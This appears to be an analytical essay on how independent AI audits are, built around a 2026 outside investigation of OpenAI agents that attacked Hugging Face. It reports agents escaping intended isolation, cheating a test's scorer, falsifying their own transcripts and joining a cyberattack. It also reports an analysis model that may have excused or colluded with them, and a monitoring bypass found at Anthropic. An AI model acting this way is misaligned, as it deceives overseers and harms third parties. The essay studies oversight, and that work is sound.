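These artificial scenarios included a history of cooperation and made the shutdown depend on the grade. Another AI model also scored many of the transcripts. An evaluator's analysis model usually reads finished transcripts without being told what will happen as a result. The experiments show that some models will protect others under certain conditions, but they don't show that this has distorted a real audit. The charitable readings METR noticed when an OpenAI model analysed transcripts of OpenAI's agents could have had any of these causes.

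### A grade for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, one of which is their ranking of evidence. The table simplifies all three.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, instructions and tools | The audited system |
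| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | An earlier or later version of the model, or some of the same tools | The company that runs the system |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most the same cloud provider | Hardly anyone after an outside witness has recorded a fingerprint |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer | No AI component | Only someone who defeats the protected computer that made the record |

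The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. A regulator-appointed auditor would score 3 on control. But if that auditor used the audited system's own model to read the system's account of itself, the other two scores would be 0, and so would the overall grade. The auditor's authority does not make up for a model with the same blind spots or for a false record. An average would give this audit a 1, but Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an average overstates the assurance, because somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness.

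A donor-funded evaluator like METR has no obvious place on the first scale, because the developer doesn't pay it but no third party can compel the developer to give it access.

The lowest-grade rule can also rank audits wrongly, even in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model. Suppose a developer's internal audit team uses tools that share no AI component with the audited agent and reads records from a protected computer. Its audit scores 1, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 1. An outside firm that the developer pays uses another company's model and reads externally witnessed logs. Its audit scores 2 on everything, so the overall grade is 2.

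The model estimates how likely each audit is to find and report a fault that the agent missed. It assumes that the internal team's tools catch about 86% of these faults and that the team reports 60% of what it finds, which gives 52%. The outside firm catches about 51% and reports 90%, which gives 46%. The internal audit therefore does better despite its lower grade, because its different tools more than make up for its weaker control. These figures are for the type of fault that each audit is least likely to detect.

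Two audits with the same overall grade can also differ greatly. A regulator's auditor whose tools shared nothing with the agent, but who relied on logs the company could rewrite, would score 3, 3 and 1. The overall grade would be 1, the same as the internal team's, but in the model this auditor would never discover that an operator had altered the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. Users could then see which weakness mattered for the claim at hand.

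Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all of these detection rates from assumed values, such as the 60% and 90% reporting rates, rather than measuring them. They estimate that an internal team using the agent's own model family has a 5.9% chance of finding and reporting certain faults, but that figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. They took the value for using another company's model from Kohli's panel, but those judges were answering questions about sentences. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find for themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in real agents to measure the rates.

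The scores can still help an evaluator decide what to fix first. An outside firm paid by a developer and using the developer's model to read the developer's logs scores 2, 0 and 1. Hiring a more distinguished firm would leave the overall grade at 0. Switching to another company's model and tools would raise it to 1, and only better records could then raise it further. People could also repeat the most important checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a human reviewer as sharing no component with the AI system, though the same cases may still be hard for both people and models.

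## A worked case: the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The company had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

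OpenAI ran its own inquiry and also invited three outsiders to examine part of the evidence: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a scientist at Redwood Research who worked under contract to METR. They wrote a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators faced all four of the dairy inspector's problems (conflict of interest, scope limitation, influence and dependence), and they published enough detail for readers to compare each one with the accountants' rules.

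### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

On 28 July METR had published its view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

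The agreement with OpenAI, reached the next day, was for the narrower kind. It set seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had they received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is sensible, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer, because a badly designed test would take some of the blame off its models. The investigators concluded that the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

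The agreement excluded every other question. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which they had been using since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

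The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, but could not search its systems and had to ask OpenAI for data. They also could not question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

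METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, equal to about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. Credits spent on the investigation cannot be used for salaries, so they are probably less of a conflict of interest than METR's hope of being invited back.

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It sent comments or redactions on four occasions, and the investigators corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis and tone. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes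 it.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this possibility "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Their motive was partly to serve the public, which learns more if developers keep inviting investigators. But METR also depends on good relations with these companies, and readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without that dependence.

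### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. The investigators also asked for the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The board held about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

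The investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of transcripts, but offered to continue with the existing ones if they could state the gap clearly. OpenAI chose the latter because collecting the rest would take substantially more time. An auditor could also accept this arrangement, provided the conclusion reflected the missing evidence.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the relevant activity their roughly 285 transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

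This was the same completeness test that revealed the furniture wholesaler's missing returns. The messages took the place of the haulage firm's list, and the transcripts that of the wholesaler's log.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. Combined with the earlier set, this made about 1,300. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. They identified a likely writer for six more, usually where part of the transcript was missing, and failed to trace one. (The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, apparently because one message appears in two categories, but this makes no difference to the result.)

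Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their final set produced "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. They found the writers of 99 out of 100 sampled messages, which is consistent with a true figure as low as about 95%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite support "well over 95%", though there is no doubt that the figure improved on 30%.

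The test had two other limits. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, whereas the wholesaler's auditor got the second list directly from the haulage firm. And because OpenAI selected the final transcripts by looking for use of the main board, an agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators had an outside check on at least part of this in Hugging Face's published timeline, and their transcripts matched the company's account of when it cut off the agents' access.

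The wider access changed the findings. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day how hard the agents had worked to manipulate their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. If the investigators had published after the second visit and disclosed that their data were incomplete, readers would have known that something might be missing, but not that the agents had tampered with the evidence.

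The only tampering the investigators found was small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler examples and found none, but could not rule them out. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. Neither is strong evidence that an agent had not skilfully altered the transcripts before anyone at OpenAI saw them.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the time. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and predicted them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were close. These checks are good evidence for the order of events, except near the start and end of a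 transcript, where known times were scarce.

### The model that read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 at a normal speed would have taken one person more than 30 working years. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation.

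The Sol agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found, picked out passages for people to read and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. They also traced the messages, so one of the main checks on OpenAI's data depended on OpenAI's model. The investigators read many messages themselves and checked transcript passages by hand, but Sol had usually chosen those passages. The investigators report three limitations.

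Sol made mistakes, and the investigators may not have caught all of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Sol's readings could also be too charitable. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another Sol agent to review it. The reviewer suggested that the summary might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change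 and the attacking agent might have believed that the project's owner had too.

Sol's second opinion was therefore further from the truth than its first. Both Sol agents may have adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which would give their errors a common cause. Wijk and colleagues noticed the problem because they understood the case themselves, but they could not do that for every anecdote. They also suspect that Sol exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would mean its bias did not always make the incident look milder.

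Finally, the method offered no protection if Sol was deliberately misleading the investigators. During the incident, Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew were unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this could make it more inclined to collude. They did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have.

These weaknesses affect the count of altered transcripts more than the central finding, that agents tampered with their records. Sol's search for tampering missed a case the investigators already knew about, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher than 96. But one confirmed example would establish that agents tampered, even if Sol's search wasn't thorough.

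The finding that agents only rarely tried to avoid detection by *people* is much weaker. It depends on Sol having found few examples, and Sol tended to excuse deception. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and said their own monitoring had found nothing notable so far, but all this reassurance came from OpenAI or its model.

OpenAI's own findings don't provide fully separate confirmation either. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The outside assessors worked from OpenAI's data, though they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Even if the two reports agree about what the agents did, a gap in that data could have misled both OpenAI and the assessors.

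### The terms compared with the audit rules

The investigators did not claim to be auditing, so the duties in the table's third column apply to them only by analogy.

| Term | What kind of issue it is | What an auditor would have had to do | What the investigators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates | Agreed subject | Ask why, and turn the work down if the choice would make it misleading | Published the dates, OpenAI's reasons and the main events outside them |
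| Seven questions, with safeguards, wider patterns and OpenAI's inquiry excluded | Agreed subject | Make sure the report claims no more than the questions cover | Listed the questions and exclusions, and named the narrow subject in the title |
| The main model was unavailable | Limitation, for any question that needs new experiments | Ask for access, go to the board if refused, look for other evidence and qualify the conclusion if a gap remains | Used the model's transcripts and disclosed the lack of access |
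| The first 285 transcripts were incomplete | Limitation | Follow the same steps | Asked for more, measured the gap and eventually got most of the missing transcripts |
| OpenAI extracted all the transcripts and messages | Dependence on the audited party's information | Test accuracy and completeness, with outside records where possible | Traced messages, tested the estimated times and looked for altered records |
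| OpenAI could redact the report and comment on drafts | Influence | Keep control of the conclusions, and disclose what is missing and why | Marked important redactions, and disclosed that comments had affected emphasis and tone |
| Free credits and the hope of future access | Conflict of interest | Find a safeguard that would satisfy a reasonable outsider, or decline the work | Took no fee, and disclosed the credits and the effect on drafting |
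| OpenAI's model did most of the analysis | Dependence on a supplied tool | Test the tool on known cases and repeat a sample of its work another way | Checked some of the work by hand, adjusted the instructions and disclosed the weaknesses |

The investigators came closest to an auditor's standard on completeness. They tested the data, found it inadequate, published the result and kept asking for more. An audit firm that discovered it was missing 70% of the relevant records would be expected to do much the same.

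The investigators fell furthest short in handling their conflict of interest, because disclosure alone is not a safeguard. Someone with no interest in future access could have compared each draft with the previous one and checked every change that softened the report. This reviewer would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the unredacted drafts, but that seems a small addition to what OpenAI had already allowed.

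The two agreed subjects are harder to judge. Studying only the attack on Hugging Face is reasonable, and the report's title does not suggest a wider scope. But the excluded matters include most of what OpenAI could have done wrong, such as training the agents badly or failing to watch them. According to Forlini, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A reader who saw only the headline that independent researchers had investigated the incident could easily assume they had also examined OpenAI's response to those signals.

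The lack of access to the main model also matters more for some questions than for others. A record made in July is probably better evidence of what the agents did then than any answer the model could give investigators in August. But the seventh question is about cause, and the obvious way to test it would be to give the model only tasks it could solve honestly and see whether it still cheated. Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board belonged to the hardest 22%. This fits the idea that impossible tasks encouraged cheating, but it does not show how the agents would have behaved without them. An auditor would have qualified the answer to the seventh question.

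### An opinion, a disclaimer or something else?

OpenAI agreed to a fixed list of questions but not to a list of tests, so the work only partly resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The investigators chose many of their own methods and drew conclusions, for example about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas an agreed-upon procedures report leaves conclusions to its readers.

The report is not an unqualified audit opinion either. The investigators had no benchmark to judge the agents against and were not checking a statement by OpenAI. The agreement did not cover confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report. The investigators fairly described their results as "preliminary answers".

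One could reasonably argue that they should have disclaimed any conclusion. Sol worked on nearly every part of the analysis, so a serious fault in Sol could have affected all seven answers. In accounting terms, the possible errors would be pervasive. Sol was also an interested party because it had taken part in the conduct it was analysing.

The argument goes too far, because much of the evidence does not depend on Sol's judgment. The investigators read messages in which agents plainly shared ways to cheat and assigned each other work. The quoted reasoning supports the account of why agents joined the attack, even if Sol chose the quotations. Hugging Face confirmed that the attack happened. Sol could have misled the investigators about numbers, motives and the importance of particular agents, but it is very unlikely that Sol led them to imagine the large-scale cooperation.

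The result is therefore closest to a set of qualified conclusions on a narrow subject, with one point on which the investigators should decline to conclude. If they had used the accountants' format, they might have written:

> The messages and transcripts support our answers to the seven questions, except for the possible effects of the matters described below. We relied mainly on OpenAI's own model to analyse the messages and transcripts, and could not experiment on the main model involved. We draw no conclusion about how often agents tried to deceive people, because the analysis model may have missed or excused such attempts.

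This is close to what they published, although their caveats are spread over many pages and footnotes. They wrote that their searches could not rule out much stronger examples of agents deceiving people. But their finding that agents "only rarely seemed motivated" to do so is a section heading, which a hurried reader will remember.

### Was it independent?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with the power to compel evidence (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that trade secrets don't justify weaker access, because outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property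 (AI Now Institute, *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*).

Some critics go further and argue that nobody should call the report independent. They say OpenAI gets the credit for an independent investigation without accepting the risks, because it chose the dates, agreed to the questions, collected the data, supplied the analysis model and could redact the text. OpenAI can also decide not to invite METR next time.

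The period that the investigators studied in detail attracts particular criticism because the agents began cooperating before it. The investigators asked for and received one transcript from 26 June, which showed an agent finding a message board that others were already using. A critic could say that the investigators should then have insisted on looking further back, or withdrawn. They reported what the transcript showed, so readers can at least see that the cooperation began earlier.

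The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI widened access when the investigators asked. It had planned a single two-day visit and could have stopped there if it wanted only a favourable headline, but it hosted three. It handed over more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which developers usually guard closely, and raised the investigators' rate limit on Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also confirmed, with a larger sample, that its first set of transcripts was badly incomplete.

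The outsiders also published details that OpenAI's report left out. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not print them in full either, but they disclosed that OpenAI had told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and had claimed that other approaches would fail. This shows that the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test.

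The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* was less generous about OpenAI's wider response, and described its inquiry and planned changes as about the least the company could do. (The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.)

Somebody sympathetic to OpenAI might worry that Cotra was biased against the company, which GAO also counts as a threat to independence. After the investigation, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the known cases of cheating six months earlier. But she also wrote that it was far more severe than she had expected, so her opinion may have come more from the evidence than from an existing bias.

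The investigation failed the accountants' test of independence in appearance. A reasonable outsider who read the admission about drafting would doubt that METR was as free to criticise OpenAI as it would be to criticise a company it never needed to work with again. The investigators may still have had independence of mind. Critics are wrong if they mean that the work was no better than OpenAI's own account, because the investigators worked for other organisations, wrote their own report, found evidence of tampering and exposed the gaps in OpenAI's data. "Outside investigation" would be an accurate name that doesn't imply more independence than the terms allowed.

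METR had identified this problem years earlier in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which described its work with developers as informal pilots and argued that evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access, which METR did not yet have. The 2026 agreement was more detailed, but it covered only one incident and gave METR no right to investigate later ones.

### What another company's model could settle

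The simplest improvement would be to repeat the analysis with a model that OpenAI did not build. It is unclear from the report whether OpenAI would have allowed this. The free credits were for Sol, and the investigators also used GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, to sort messages by topic.

OpenAI would understandably have objected to sending its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, which could learn from it how to train its own models. But OpenAI could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so the transcripts never left the company. That model would probably have been less capable than Sol and made more mistakes. This would be acceptable for a second reading meant to find cases for people to check.

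The investigators could first have tested the new model on the 96 transcripts with known tampering, and on the known case that Sol had missed. If it did reasonably well, they could have used it to search all 1,300 for attempts to deceive people. Searching a random tenth would have taken less work, but if 13 transcripts contained a serious attempt, a sample of 130 would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing them all.

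If the second model found clear examples that Sol had overlooked, people could confirm them by reading the passages. The investigators would then know that Sol's reassurance was wrong, but not whether Sol had been careless, biased or dishonest. They could also compare how the two models described the same events, including the malicious change to the Hugging Face project. If only Sol made excuses for the agents, that would suggest a problem specific to Sol or OpenAI's models.

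Agreement between the models would be less informative, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Agreement would make a deliberate cover-up by Sol less likely, but both models could still have misread the agents' compressed and confusing messages. Human readers would need to check a random sample as well as the passages a model picked out.

A rerun with a second model would test the report's least certain finding at modest cost, and OpenAI could still allow one if it has kept the transcripts. The second model could not recover activity missing from the transcripts or detect an alteration that left no trace. It also could not show how the main model would have behaved with honest, solvable tasks, or answer the questions that the agreement excluded. OpenAI would still have the right to redact any non-public information from the rerun.

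## Arrangements that limit the audited party's control

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's control extended from choosing the investigators to redacting their report. A reform that removes one of a developer's powers may leave the others in place. For example, an evaluator with a generous grant still needs the developer to give it access to its systems.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has some of the most detailed binding rules on auditing technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. It doesn't apply to AI developers as such. The company must give the auditors "access to all relevant data and premises", answer their questions, and refrain from hampering or unduly influencing them. The auditor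 can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the report must explain anything the auditor could not examine. The company may remove confidential information before publishing the report, but it must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals. Regulators can therefore tell whether the company removed a passage to protect confidential information or to hide an embarrassing finding. Evaluators of AI models usually have no official body that reads their complete reports.

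The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the developers that sign it. Appendix 3.5, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code makes an exception if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, but it favours a developer that doesn't search very hard.

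In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what "independent" and "qualified" should mean for these evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). By then, the code already called for developers to use independent evaluators.

The Illinois Act comes closer to requiring a conventional audit. Large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The Act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards should bring in rules on conflicts of interest and evidence. But the auditor assesses compliance partly against the developer's own safety framework, so a developer that promised very little might pass easily.

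California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developers write these summaries themselves, and California doesn't require an audit.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Restricting the list of eligible auditors would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. They would standardise the terms of engagement so that a developer couldn't get weaker terms by choosing a different auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

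Under an accreditation scheme, a lenient auditor would risk its right to work as well as its reputation. But the accrediting body would need to be able to recognise good work, and standards for examining AI are still new. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Strict entry requirements could also keep out small evaluators while the field is short of people.

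In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays assessors, instead of each developer choosing and paying its own. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million to $50 million for spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. That is roughly what a large listed US company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can raise antitrust concerns. The nonprofit would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

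Like the Gujarat reform, the fund would pay auditors centrally and stop the audited party from choosing its auditor, but it would not include surprise back-checks. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial money. The fund would need protection from its contributors, because if companies could cut their contributions after a harsh report, it would have much the same reason to please them as an ordinary auditor has to please a client. Setting contributions by a fixed formula would help only if companies couldn't leave the fund.

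A fund also can't make a developer admit the assessor that the fund has picked. International nuclear inspection offers a possible compromise. Countries must consent to the individual inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends, partly to protect industrial secrets, but they can't replace the agency with a friendlier one. Similarly, a developer could object to an individual assessor who was about to join a competitor, but the fund would still choose the organisation.

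### Access and scope

Charnock and colleagues recommend "embedded assessments", in which outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and examine its internal systems, staff and documents. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is the closer match. They could request more access as new questions came up, and the developer would grant each request unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing.

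In most evaluations, the outside evaluator has to explain why it needs something. If it were instead entitled to the same access as the developer's own risk staff, a developer that withheld its incident log would have to explain why, and the evaluator could ask for a version without customers' names if privacy was the reason. But the developer decides what its risk staff can see, so if they couldn't read the training team's messages, the evaluator couldn't either.

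METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 showed how much an outside examiner can learn by working inside a company. Anthropic's monitoring covered only the activity that its software attributed to Claude Code. The METR researcher could make an agent's activity look as if it came from elsewhere, and so avoid monitoring, by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs). METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

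Charnock and colleagues also want to limit the developer's control over scope. Evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions it gives them, and whether its models are aligned throughout training and use. The work would be continuous, so the developer couldn't invite evaluators only when it expected good results. Regulators in other industries already provide continuous oversight. At least two inspectors from the US nuclear regulator work at each nuclear plant, and bank examiners are permanently present at US institutions with assets above $500 billion.

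The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is more modest and sets conditions for ordinary evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of evaluation organisations, so the standard comes from evaluators themselves. But they can't enforce it, and even SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, got far less time with OpenAI's Astra than the standard recommends. Governments can give such standards some authority. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued its own guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but guidance can't compel a developer to open its systems.

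Readers would at least know how much access an auditor had if audits used the assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues. They suggest the first level, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The most advanced developers should soon reach the second, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

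A published level would make it harder to present a week of API tests as a full audit. But a single level, like the lowest-score grade for independence, could hide which part of the work was weak. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapsed automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. For example, an opinion on a model's safeguards might lapse when the developer replaced the safety filter.

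### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators with "ongoing access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in mid-October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

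OpenAI's first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, followed on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House document signed that September. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | Whom they can talk to | What they can publish |
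|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most systems open to risk assessment staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic's staff, whom the company encourages to share information | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it can ask for others | Two reports, with limits on evidence from conversations |
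| Transluce at OpenAI, for about six weeks | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Its findings, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has come much closer to the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend, but it excludes model architecture, which may still matter for some conclusions. For instance, an evaluator judging whether monitors could read a model's reasoning would need to know if a new design let the model do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's terms are also less generous to its other evaluators. NDTV describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio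 more access and publication rights afterwards.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving research team members in many cases and for giving each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

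An audit's scope can be narrow without being hand-picked by the audited party, as in METR's agreement with OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in one run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. But the run is OpenAI's largest so far, and size is a more objective criterion than OpenAI's preference. METR also sets its own priorities within the run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

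Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit and, in accounting terms, is closer to consulting. Goodfire will use its own software to study the inside of OpenAI's models, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers, whom it will help fix training problems. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that had recently discussed a sale to the audited party would have to persuade a reasonable outsider that the prospect of a sale no longer influenced it.

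### Who controls publication

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrow kinds of sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it rejected the others.

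METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the limits on redaction matter. This project, which began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

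METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The redactions limited how METR could explain its more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of those estimates (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

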